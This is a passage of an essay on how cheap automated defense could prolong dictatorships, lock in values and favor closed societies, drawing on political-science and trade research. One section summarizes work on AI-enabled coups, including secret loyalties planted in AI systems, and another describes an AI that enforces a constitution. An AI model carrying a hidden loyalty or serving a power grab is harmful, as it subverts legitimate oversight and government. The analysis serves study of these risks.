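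Producers would keep this influence only while the defense depends on them. If a shield works for decades once built, they have influence only during its construction. A government with oil or mineral revenue could buy its drones abroad without relying on its own producers. If factories could run themselves, even an endless war of attrition would not require anyone's cooperation.

In the model, automated border defenses on their own would help inclusive states a little. They might also substitute for outsiders, who are hard to find once every army on the planet can reach every other. The danger comes from automated occupation. Edward I needed 30 men at Conwy, who had to be fed, paid and kept loyal. If cameras and armed drones could hold a conquered city, an empire could keep it even if its citizens had no interest in the place.

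Some defensive weapons, such as missile interceptors, are useless for patrolling a street. But a drone that can recognize and stop an intruder at a border needs little modification to do the same at a checkpoint in a conquered town. A government that buys such drones to guard its border therefore also gets much of what it needs for an occupation, even if it isn't planning one.

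## Tyrannies behind secure borders

Orwell expected the atomic bomb to protect governments from both their neighbors and their subjects. A drone that patrols borders and towns might do the same. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), Orwell argued that weapons that are expensive or hard to make favor despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic.

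The bomb seemed the most expensive weapon yet. Orwell thought two or three enormous states would own it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and rule the world between them. None could conquer another, and their subjects would lose all power to revolt. He feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". Two years later, in an essay for the Partisan Review series *The Future of Socialism*, he compared this stalemate with an American atomic attack on the Soviet Union and a later war that would wipe out the world's industrial centers. He thought the stalemate the worst of the three, because such states might not change for thousands of years.

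Orwell assumed that the atomic bomb would protect rulers from both foreigners and their own subjects. So far it has mostly protected them from foreigners. Nobody has conquered a country that had nuclear weapons, but the bomb is little use against a crowd or a disloyal general. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and its army overthrew its government in October 1999. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and gave up Algeria two years later.

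### How dictators lose power

How much a secure border alone would prolong tyrannies depends on how often foreigners end them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish the cause for 303.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced him out (a coup) | 205 | 68% |
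| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A coup here means any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers, such as Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The count omits natural deaths, elections and other constitutional exits, so foreigners account for less than 5 percent of all departures, and coups also make up a smaller share. In one dataset cited in a Saylor Academy course, which covers all autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, a third fell to coups and 7 percent to nonviolent mass protest.

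Khrushchev's fall did not free the Soviet people, because the Communist Party kept ruling. To account for cases like this, Geddes, Wright and Frantz tracked regimes instead of leaders in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group supplies the leaders and whose interests count. They found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. By 2010, 226 of these had ended and 54 were still in power.

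They attribute only three of those endings to foreign occupation alone: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. This narrow category leaves out wars in which foreign troops fought beside a regime's domestic opponents, so it seems to exclude Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979.

Geddes and her colleagues compare regimes ended by force, including coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions, with those ended by elections or by rule changes made by insiders. They don't report a separate share for elections. Among the regimes that fell, force ended more than 80 percent of those in which one man had controlled policy and appointments, and more than 60 percent of those run by a dominant party. Military regimes more often negotiated their way out.

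Fewer than one in five of the forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. Force may not be the reason, since the regimes that hold on until they are forced out may also leave behind the worst conditions for building a democracy. Still, the figures give little reason to think that invasion has reliably replaced tyranny with freedom.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what secure borders would have changed. Suppose each cause of removal has a constant chance of occurring each year, and the causes don't affect one another. If a cause accounts for a share s of all removals, then eliminating it gives

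new average tenure = old average tenure / (1 − s)

Dictators in these data lasted about seven years on average, and regimes about twice as long. Without the 16 foreign interventions in Svolik's count, the average dictator would have lasted about 7.4 years, or five months longer. Without the three occupations, the average regime would have lasted about two months longer. If foreign force had really decided ten times as many cases, removing it would have added about two years to the average regime.

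These small numbers come from a period when conquest was already rare. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016. Coups were again very common, but wars between states and foreign interventions each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. War ended regimes most often around the Napoleonic wars and at the end of the Second World War.

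The longer record includes democracies, such as those that Germany overran in 1940, and secure borders would have saved them too. It also counts smaller changes as the end of a regime. Geddes and her colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues count a new one after the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and another after the coup of 1953. The importance of foreign force therefore depends partly on how much change counts as the end of a regime.

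The averages are also a poor guide to the dictators whom people would most want to see fall. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten them from those who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. Coups seldom remove the second kind. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, rebels helped by NATO aircraft overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. If foreigners removed a third of such rulers, secure borders would lengthen their average rule by half. The one-third figure is invented, but the true share is probably well above 5 percent.

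The mix of causes is also changing. According to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent by the time it was written. Coups have become rarer partly for that reason and partly because Western governments began suspending aid to people who overthrow elected governments. If coups keep declining, the other causes, including invasion, will matter more.

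### What fear of invasion did to bad governments

Dictators who never lost a war may still have governed differently because they feared losing one. Several harsh governments reformed after a military humiliation. Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, and a year later Prussia's king issued an edict abolishing serfdom. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 and freed more than 20 million serfs in 1861. After American warships forced their way into Japanese ports in the 1850s, a new government abolished the privileges of the samurai, opened schools across the country and, in 1889, adopted a constitution.

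These rulers wanted stronger states, and freer subjects were mostly a means to that end. In 1815, with Napoleon back in France, the Prussian king promised his people a constitution, but the danger passed and he never kept the promise. Fear of foreign powers didn't always bring lasting reform, either. China lost one war after another in the nineteenth century, but when its emperor attempted broad reforms in 1898, his aunt ended them after about a hundred days.

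Competition between states could also favor decent government if decent governments won more wars. The political scientist David Lake found in 1992 that democracies had won about four-fifths of their wars against autocracies since 1816. He argued that democratic governments take less from their people, so their economies are richer and their citizens are more willing to support a war.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and 63 percent of those in which they were the target. Dictatorships won 60 and 34 percent, respectively. Reiter and Stam disagreed with Lake about the reason, arguing that elected leaders, who need public consent, start mainly wars they expect to win, and that democracies' soldiers fight with more initiative.

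Michael Desch replied that many of these wars are unfair tests. In some, the democracy was so much stronger that any government in its place would have won. In others, it fought beside a dictatorship that did much of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did against Germany. After removing the doubtful cases, he found that the type of government hardly affected who won. His objection is strongest against Lake's explanation, because a rich democracy may win through wealth it had before it became democratic.

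If Reiter and Stam are right, democracies are good at choosing which wars to start, but that skill is worth little when defense is so cheap that no invasion succeeds. The loss may be small, though, because a democracy that wins a war doesn't usually replace the loser's government with a democratic one. West Germany and Japan after 1945 were exceptions. The fortification model, in which extractive states start more of the fights, suggests that democracies may not have had this advantage for most of history.

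Postcolonial Africa is closer to a test of how states develop without the fear of conquest. In 1964 its newly independent governments pledged to respect the borders that the colonial powers had left. Jeffrey Herbst argued in 1990 that this spared them wars but also removed a pressure that had built strong states in Europe. European kings who feared losing land had to count their subjects, tax them and set up offices to do both. An African president who controlled only his capital could still be recognized as ruler of the whole country and collect aid on its behalf.

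Boaz Atzili later added that fixed borders can make war more likely. States that others are forbidden to conquer can stay weak indefinitely, and weak states have more civil wars, which spread to neighboring countries. His main example is Congo, which Mobutu Sese Seko ruled as Zaire from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu let most of the roads decay and often left his soldiers unpaid, yet no neighbor annexed his territory. Foreign troops crossed the border when Rwanda and Uganda helped rebels overthrow him, but the border stayed where it was.

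Mobutu's border depended on a promise between governments, not on cheap defense. Defenses that could keep out foreign troops would have protected him better. But a weak state might be unable to build or maintain them, so cheap defense could still favor somewhat competent governments, though not kind ones. European states under threat became good at collecting taxes, including Prussia and Russia, where most peasants were serfs at the time.

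Foreign danger also gave rulers an excuse for repression. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot about 111,000 people in an operation against supposed Polish spies. Poland bordered the Soviet Union and had an army, which made the accusations easier to believe, but very few of the victims could have been spies.

A dictator can also create the danger himself. On 30 March 1982, Argentine police broke up a large protest against the military government. Three days later the army seized the Falkland Islands, and crowds gathered in the same part of Buenos Aires to cheer. Britain retook the islands in June, and by the end of 1983 Argentina had an elected president. Under Svolik's categories, a dictator's fall after a failed invasion like this one could count as a coup or a negotiated exit, so war brings down more dictators than his 16 cases suggest.

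Geddes and her colleagues offer a reason some rulers take such gambles. Among leaders of one-man dictatorships, 69 percent were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects to die if he loses power may see little to lose in starting a war that has a small chance of saving him. Very strong defenses would reduce that chance further, which would spare the neighbors but also deprive his opponents of a defeat that might have brought him down.

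The threat of invasion gives a ruler a reason to govern better and an excuse to govern worse. Secure borders remove both, but they probably remove the reason more completely. A ruler reforms out of fear of invasion only if he believes in the danger himself, but he can use it as an excuse as long as his subjects believe in it or are afraid to dispute it.

### Rulers who are also safe at home

In Svolik's account, every dictator must keep the excluded majority from rebelling and his allies from replacing him. So far, dictators have had to rely on other people to do both.

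In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in the country. Some 100,000 people came, and they began demanding that he resign. He offered higher salaries, then ordered his security forces to clear the streets. When the protests spread, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. If his forces had been machines that reliably obeyed him, they would have kept firing on the protesters.

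A dictator and allies such as his generals may agree to share power, but no court can make him keep the agreement. They can punish him only by rebelling, which may get them killed. If he takes a little more than his share, they may let it pass, and after several times they may be too weak to stop him. In most of the 205 coups in Svolik's data, the allies presumably acted before that point.

Advanced AI could supply the missing enforcer. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill summarizes a proposal from *AGI and Lock-in* for a constitution that would enforce itself:

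1. The rulers train an advanced AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. They give the AI the means. It could run the country itself, or they could build every police and military machine to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AI and stop anyone from building machines that don't obey.
3. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
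4. They reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions have changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

A group of oligarchs could use such a system to guarantee each member's share of power, leaving none of them much reason to plot. Voters could use it to guarantee elections and term limits, which no president could then ignore. Whether it protected rulers or their subjects would depend on who wrote the constitution, and that would probably be whoever held power when the technology arrived.

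A single country could set up such a system, and MacAskill thinks it could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Cheap defense would make that share much easier to keep. The plan also depends on training an AI to pursue exactly the intended goal. If the rulers got that wrong, the checks in the fourth step would preserve the mistake.

A ruler who didn't age, or who could copy his mind onto computers, would never have to hand over power. Rulers who could choose what new people want would not need to persuade or frighten them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems that somebody has designed, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences as well. He points out that a dictatorship over such a population would not need to spy on anyone, because its subjects would sincerely support it. Adults might even make their own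 beliefs permanent. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind.

Such a population would be a contented tyranny in a more literal sense, since the subjects would be content too. Observers might disagree about whether the regime treats its subjects badly, but the regime would not be open to correction. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works the same way, it would stop once each generation could copy its opinions into the next.

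Svolik's counts can show how these changes interact with a secure border. The table keeps the seven-year average and treats his five causes as the only ways to lose power, so it leaves out old age.

| Causes removed | Average rule with ordinary borders | Average rule with perfect borders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 7.4 years |
| Coups | 22 years | 26 years |
| All domestic causes | 133 years | No limit |

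The same border adds five months to the first ruler's time in power and about four years to the second's. For the third, foreign intervention was the only danger left, so a perfect border removes the last limit on his rule. Similarly, a ruler who had dealt with the other threats to his power would gain far more from not aging than dictators would today. The earlier estimate that dictators would last only about four more years if nobody aged is low because so many other things bring them down.

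The 133-year figure should not be taken literally, because foreign governments would behave differently if a neighbor's tyranny had become permanent. They might intervene sooner, or give up. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

### A last coup

The technology that prevents coups could also make them easier. Coups have usually needed many officers and officials to take part, or at least stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could replace those people with AI systems. They describe three routes. A head of state might openly build an army of machines loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company might hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

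These plotters would already be inside the country, so a secure border wouldn't stop them. Once they had seized power, it would protect them from foreign countries that might otherwise help restore the old government. Pervez Musharraf, who took power in Pakistan in a 1999 coup, resigned in 2008 under threat of impeachment by politicians he had once pushed aside. After an AI-enabled coup, there might be no such politicians, or they might have no way to force the new rulers out.

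Dictators would face this danger too. A ruler with a million soldiers can survive the treachery of a few, but one whose soldiers all run on the same software could lose power because of a single dishonest engineer. He would have good reason to want thorough checks for hidden loyalties, which Davidson and his colleagues also recommend for democracies. But a dictator would only need to check that the systems won't help someone else seize power, whereas a democracy also needs to make sure they won't help its own president do so.

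MacAskill also thinks that people who manage to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If so, one successful coup followed by perfect security could entrench a ruler much worse than someone picked at random, even if most people would make tolerable rulers.

### Control of the air

Settlements in space could give rulers great power over their subjects without advanced AI. In *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argued that extreme conditions and vast distances would encourage isolation and self-sufficiency, and that tyranny would grow easily in such places. He also blamed the way people would have to build the first communities. In other writing he has stressed the importance of the air supply.

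Peasants who hated their king could sometimes flee to the hills, but nobody can walk out of a settlement on Mars and survive, so whoever runs the oxygen plant has power over everyone there. Even without threatening to cut off the air, a ruler could control people by deciding who has a pressure suit, which doors open and who may board the next ship. Rulers would also have a legitimate reason to watch people closely, because one angry resident with the right tools could kill everybody by damaging the hull.

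But a ruler can also depend on the residents. Suppose a settlement of 200 people has six engineers who know how to keep the air clean. The governor breathes the same air, so if all six refuse to work, he has to bargain with them. They would have leverage like that of the rowers in Athens, but only until machines could do the maintenance. The other residents would have much less influence, unless the engineers bargained on their behalf.

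Building several separate habitats, each with its own oxygen plant and room for guests, could reduce the danger by giving people somewhere to go if one governor turned cruel. This costs more than a single large plant, and the founders of a small colony may not want to pay for it. Anyone who wants freer settlements would probably have to insist on separate habitats before construction, since the residents would have little power to demand them later.

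If space is also easy to defend, outsiders could do little to help people in a badly governed settlement. A rescue fleet might take years to arrive and would then have to capture a fragile habitat without killing the people inside. Cockell suggests that liberty on Earth may eventually depend on liberty in space. Settlements that could not conquer Earth might still outgrow it, and most people would then live under whatever governments the settlements had.

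### Whom the border protects

Two invasions show that a perfect border can help or harm the people behind it. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a communist government from relaxing censorship and allowing more open debate. A perfect border would have protected those reforms. But it would also have stopped Vietnam from driving the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh in January 1979, after the regime had caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians in less than four years.

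Vietnam invaded because Khmer Rouge troops had been crossing the border and massacring Vietnamese villagers, not out of kindness. Perfect defenses on both sides would have prevented those raids as well as the invasion, so Vietnam would have had little reason to intervene. Victims of a tyranny can seldom count on rescue, and they are most likely to get it when the tyrant also attacks somebody else. Cheap defense would leave them with rulers who are cruel only at home, and foreigners have usually tolerated such rulers.

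A secure border therefore helps subjects when the likely invader is worse than their own government, or when they have some chance of improving that government themselves. That chance can come from elections, an army that might refuse to shoot them, or a ruler who needs their work. The right to leave would also help. If none of these conditions holds, the border protects only their rulers.

Much depends on whether borders become secure before rulers can make themselves safe at home. Dictatorships have lasted about 14 years on average, and at that rate only about 3 percent would survive for 50. If the gap were 50 years, nearly all of today's dictatorships would probably fall during it, although new ones would replace many of them. More than a third of monarchies might survive, because they have failed at only about 2 percent a year. If both kinds of security had arrived together in 2010, they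 would have preserved 54 dictatorships, one of which governed about a fifth of the world's people.

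## Closed and isolated societies

The largest of those dictatorships, China, was also one of the world's biggest trading countries in 2010. It let millions of its citizens travel abroad, but its censors blocked Facebook and many foreign news sites. Saudi Arabia exported oil across the world for decades but issued hardly any tourist visas until 2019. A government can close its country to goods, people or ideas separately.

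Societies also close for different reasons. Some fear attack. In 1882 the British government stopped work on a tunnel under the English Channel because generals feared that a French army might seize the British end, and the military didn't drop its objection until 1955. Others want to protect their beliefs, as when a sect forbids its members to read outsiders' books. Governments do this too if their authority depends on claims that a foreign newspaper could easily refute.

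Cheap defense should weaken the first motive, fear of invasion, because a tunnel is much less frightening if no army can get through it. It does not weaken the second, fear of conversion, and might strengthen it. If nobody can take land by force, converting its owner becomes one of the few ways left to gain control of it. Rivals might spend on missionaries what they used to spend on soldiers, and anyone who wanted to keep their beliefs would have more reason to shut outsiders out.

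### Japan and North Korea

The Tokugawa family, which ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, began its policy of seclusion in 1639. According to the economists Bernhofen and Brown in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), the rulers felt threatened by Japanese converts to Christianity and the Portuguese who supported them. Christian peasants had just fought a large rebellion, and officials suspected that missionaries were preparing the way for a European conquest.

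Japan's government forbade its people to leave the home islands and allowed only the Dutch and Chinese to trade there. It limited the Dutch to one ship a year and confined them to a tiny island in Nagasaki harbor.

Japan stayed secluded through the eighteenth century, when no European power was in a position to invade, which suggests that fear of conquest wasn't the main reason. The shogun relaxed the ban on foreign books in 1720, but Christian books stayed banned and his subjects still couldn't leave the country. Trade shrank further. At its height, 10 to 15 Chinese junks came each year, but by the 1820s only three or four did, partly because Japan wanted to keep its copper and silver.

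Japan ended its seclusion when foreign powers again became a threat. After Britain defeated China in the first Opium War, the shogun's government withdrew its standing order to fire on foreign ships. An American squadron arrived in 1853, and Japan signed a treaty in 1858 that opened its ports to trade in July 1859. If Japan had been able to sink the squadron cheaply, seclusion could have lasted much longer.

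North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and by the end of 2017 it had missiles that could probably reach the United States. Few governments have done more to discourage an invasion. But in December 2020 North Korea passed a law that punishes watching South Korean films with up to 15 years of forced labor and allows the death penalty for distributing them. The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. The pandemic explains much of that fall, because the government sealed the border in January 2020, but disease control doesn't explain the law against South Korean films.

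North Korea's own restrictions are loosest on goods. It buys what it can from China, and foreign sanctions block much of the rest. Its rulers most want to keep out evidence of how well South Koreans live. Their motive differs from a sect's, since they protect the country's official beliefs mainly because those beliefs help keep them in power, but a secure border removes neither motive.

Two cases can't prove much, and North Korea's leaders may still expect an American attack whatever weapons they have. But both countries stayed closed to ideas even after invasion became less likely.

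### What ending trade costs

Closed societies give up the gains from trade, so they could lose share to open ones even if nobody attacks them. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a large family of standard trade models all give the same formula for the share of real income a country would lose by ending trade:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes on domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which imports fall relative to domestic goods when the cost of trading rises by 1 percent. (The paper writes ε as a negative number, which changes the sign in the exponent.)

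The formula works because shoppers' choices show how good the domestic substitutes are. If a small rise in the price of foreign shoes makes everyone buy local ones, local shoes are nearly as good and losing the foreign ones would do little harm, so a high ε means a small loss. Ending trade raises λ to 1, and the formula converts that change into lost income.

For the United States in 2000, λ was 0.93. With an ε of 5, ending all trade would have cost 1.4 percent of income. The other rows apply the formula to other countries, real or imaginary.

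| Share spent on domestic goods (λ) | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.93 (United States, 2000) | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 6.7% |

Japan's imports had reached almost 4 percent of GDP by the mid-1870s, so the first row should roughly describe Japan. Bernhofen and Brown found a much larger gain from opening, which they measured as the extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with free trade. They valued the goods Japan imported and exported between 1868 and 1875 at the prices of the closed years. At those prices, the imports were worth more than the exports by at most 8 or 9 percent of GDP. In a later summary, they put the gain at about 7 percent and noted that newer trade models predict smaller gains.

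Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woolen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its gunmaking had stagnated for two hundred years. This probably explains much of the gap between the two methods, because the formula applies one elasticity to all goods and so undervalues the few that a country can't make well itself.

The economist Richard Huber had earlier estimated Japan's gain at up to 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown object that his comparison runs into the late 1870s, when Western machinery was starting to arrive, and that he measured urban workers' wages instead of national income. Later research found that those wages rose only modestly, if at all.

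Two centuries of near-total closure therefore cost Japan less than a tenth of its income in forgone trade. A ruler who thought foreign priests might overthrow him would probably accept that loss readily.

### The cost of missing ideas

Bernhofen and Brown think the long-run gains from trade are probably much larger than the ones they measured. When Japan opened, its people still spun cotton by hand, much as Europeans had a century earlier, and made iron in small batches by methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. New machinery abroad had cut the real price of cotton cloth by three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840. The Dutch told the Japanese about some of these inventions, but almost nobody in Japan used them.

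Income per person in one advanced region of Japan grew by about 0.4 percent a year before the opening, while Japan as a whole grew by about 1.5 percent a year later in the century. At those rates, the faster economy would gain a lead equal to the entire 8 percent gain from trade in about seven years, and after 50 years it would be some 70 percent richer than the slower one. Foreign ideas can't account for all of the faster growth, since the new government also abolished the old class system and built schools.

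Kremer (1993) studied a longer and harsher case of isolation, which began when rising seas cut several populations off from one another at the end of the last ice age. In his model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention is available to everybody who hears of it. A larger connected population therefore improves its technology faster, and better technology feeds more people. If the model is right, the regions with the most land should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

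| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make the bone tools their ancestors had used. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

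The people of Flinders Island, north of Tasmania, died out roughly 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. *The archaeology of isolation?* reports that surveys of the surrounding islands indicate they had no boats in which to leave. Tasmania's own isolation lasted about 10,000 years, the longest on record according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, and ended with the destruction of its society, when the Tasmanians faced guns.

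Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's model, fitted to the Old World, predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. Other research gives the idea mixed support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found simpler tools on islands with fewer people, but notes that two earlier studies found no such relationship. Those studies used continental populations and had no data on how much contact the groups had with each other.

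In Kremer's model, isolation slows technological progress more in a small society than in a large one. If 1 percent of humanity seals itself off, its technology improves about a hundredth as fast as everyone else's. If half of humanity does so, both halves slow down equally. A very large closed empire might therefore not fall behind its neighbors at all.

A society can also avoid most of the lost growth by filtering what it lets in, importing machine tools and engineering journals while burning political pamphlets. Perfect filtering would be hard, since engineers who read foreign journals learn other things as well. But because a society can filter, closure to technical ideas slows growth far more than closure to moral or political ones.

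### Once there is nothing left to invent

Kremer's model has no upper limit on technology. Technological maturity would be such a limit, and a society that closed itself off after reaching it would miss no inventions. Forethought points out that invention would probably slow well before that point, as fewer unexplored possibilities remain, so the disadvantage of being closed would shrink gradually.

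The ordinary gains from trade would shrink too. If every society can make nearly everything, domestic goods are nearly perfect substitutes for imports, so ε is very high. With an ε of 50, the American loss from ending trade falls from 1.4 percent to about 0.15 percent. Small populations would also be much safer than the Flinders Islanders were, because advanced societies could foresee and manage most droughts, floods and diseases.

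If an enclave closes before maturity and has to invent everything by itself, it may mature centuries or millennia late, after open societies have claimed most of the stars. It would then be left with a small share permanently, even though closure no longer held it back.

Before technological maturity, a society that shut out moral critics usually shut out some useful inventions too. After maturity, it could ignore its critics for a million years without any material loss.

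### Hostility and sacrifice

Long peace might also make people less hostile to outsiders, which is another reason to hope for openness. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated how war could have shaped both hostility and generosity among early humans.

Their simulated people inherit two traits. They are either tolerant or parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, and either altruistic or selfish. There are 20 groups with 26 people each, and every generation runs as follows:

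1. Groups meet in pairs. The chance of a friendly meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If both are 90 percent tolerant, it is 81 percent.
2. At a friendly meeting, each tolerant person gains from each tolerant person on the other side. Parochial people gain nothing.
3. A hostile meeting may turn into war, and is more likely to when one side has many more fighters. Only parochial altruists fight, because only they are both hostile and willing to risk death for the group.
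4. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If one side wins, it also kills some of the losers, and its children fill the empty places.
5. Within each group, altruists pay for something that everyone shares. People then have children in proportion to how well they have done, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes simulations in which everyone starts out tolerant and selfish. Over many thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In one, most people are parochial altruists and wars are common, killing 3.6 percent of the population each generation. Archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests the real figure for early humans was more than three times as high. In the other, most people are tolerant and selfish,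 wars are rare, and groups benefit from dealing with one another. The population switches between the two states suddenly and infrequently.

Neither hostility nor altruism spreads on its own in this model, because each leaves a person worse off than his neighbors. They spread together because groups with many parochial altruists, who have both traits, win wars. If war became rare, selection would work against both traits. Groups would eventually be peaceful and friendly toward each other, but few people would be willing to make sacrifices for fellow members.

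Hostility might also take a long time to fade. If war ended when only 10 percent of each group was tolerant, the chance of a friendly meeting would be 1 percent, and a tolerant person who had one would find only two or three partners, compared with about 23 if 90 percent were tolerant. The average advantage of being tolerant would be about 700 times smaller than in the 90 percent case, but altruists would sacrifice just as much. Altruism would therefore probably disappear before hostility did, leaving people selfish and still hostile until mutation and chance produced enough tolerant people for friendly contact to be beneficial. Even then, selection for tolerance would be weak at technological maturity, when groups have little to gain from one another.

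The model deliberately omits some other ways altruism can spread, such as generous groups sending out more migrants. It also describes genes changing over thousands of years, whereas opinions about foreigners can change within a generation. And a modern state doesn't need altruists to fund its roads, because it can tax selfish people. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that peace improves every part of what this account calls benign values at once. War may have encouraged people to look after their own as well as to be cruel, and cheap defense would remove both influences.

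### Smaller countries

In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argue that a lower threat of war leads to smaller countries. A large population can share the cost of an army, but it also contains more people who disagree about how to run the country. When armies matter less, more regions find it worthwhile to secede.

Suppose defending a country costs $10 billion a year whatever its size. In a country of 10 million, each person pays $1,000. If a province of 1 million became independent, each person there would have to pay $10,000, which is probably too much. If cheap defense cut the total to $1 billion, each would pay $1,000 in an independent province, compared with $100 in the larger country. They might well accept paying an extra $900 a year to govern themselves.

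Small countries can't make everything they need, so they depend more on trade. Singapore's imports and exports add up to about three times its GDP. By the trade formula, a country that buys half its goods abroad would lose almost 13 percent of its income by closing, about nine times the share the United States would lose. Cheap defense could therefore make closing more costly by breaking up large countries, which lose the smallest share of their income when they close.

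This is probably the best economic reason to expect a well-defended world to be open, at least before technological maturity. But it applies only to governments that care about their people's income. If independence became easier, a strict sect of 50,000 could also set up its own state and accept poverty to preserve its purity. A world of small countries could have both more trading cities and more closed enclaves than today's.

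Alesina and Spolaore also found that when countries break up, part of the money saved by peace goes to the new countries' separate defenses, and that more borders can mean more local conflicts. Cheap defense would make those conflicts less dangerous, but they might be just as bitter.

### Minds that close themselves

So far, closing a society to ideas has required censors, border guards or distance. Forethought's essay describes a technology that would make these unnecessary by letting people edit their own minds. They could make a belief immune to evidence, as in the earlier example of the zealot. This would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs are stored in code, but better neuroscience might eventually allow it for biological people too.

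People other than zealots may also make their commitments permanent. MacAskill suggests that a party member might make his loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Communities might press their members to adopt a permanent horror of views they now condemn, such as racism or communism. Anyone who refused would look suspicious, much as a person who won't swear an oath does now.

Some preferences would also lead people to refuse to change them. If a person chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, he will turn down every later chance to change. He might make this choice in a moment of enthusiasm at age twenty and still be living by it when he is two million years old.

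A person like this can travel, trade and read whatever he likes. If the closed belief doesn't affect what he produces, he has none of the disadvantages that slowed Japan, so selection through growth has almost no effect on the belief.

Some people might fix their most important beliefs as a defense. If a stranger could talk you into almost anything, doing so beforehand would be ordinary caution. Someone might also make himself permanently unable to enjoy cruelty, which seems good. But people in every century have been certain of things that later generations found appalling. A slave owner in 1800 with the technology to fix his beliefs could have made his views on slavery permanent and considered it an act of conscience.

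### When an enclave matters

The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, perhaps a hundred of them, drive off visitors with arrows. The Indian government forbids anyone to approach, partly because outside diseases could kill them all. Their way of life has no effect on the rest of humanity, and few people think anyone should force contact on them.

Isolation can be useful. In 1918 the American governor of Samoa's eastern islands kept out ships that might carry influenza, and nobody there died of it. Officials in the western islands let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the people there died. A few societies that live apart could similarly survive a disaster or a mistaken idea that spread through all the others.

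A small enclave can grow. The Amish, who refuse many modern goods and end most schooling at about 14, number roughly 400,000 in North America and have been doubling about every 20 years, mostly through large families. At that rate there would be some 400 million of them in two centuries. Growth that fast seldom lasts so long, but the Amish show that a fairly closed community can become a larger part of the population without conquest, wealth or many converts. Small enclaves could also hold a lot between them, since a thousand enclaves with a thousandth of the galaxy each would own all of it, even if each share was negligible on its own.

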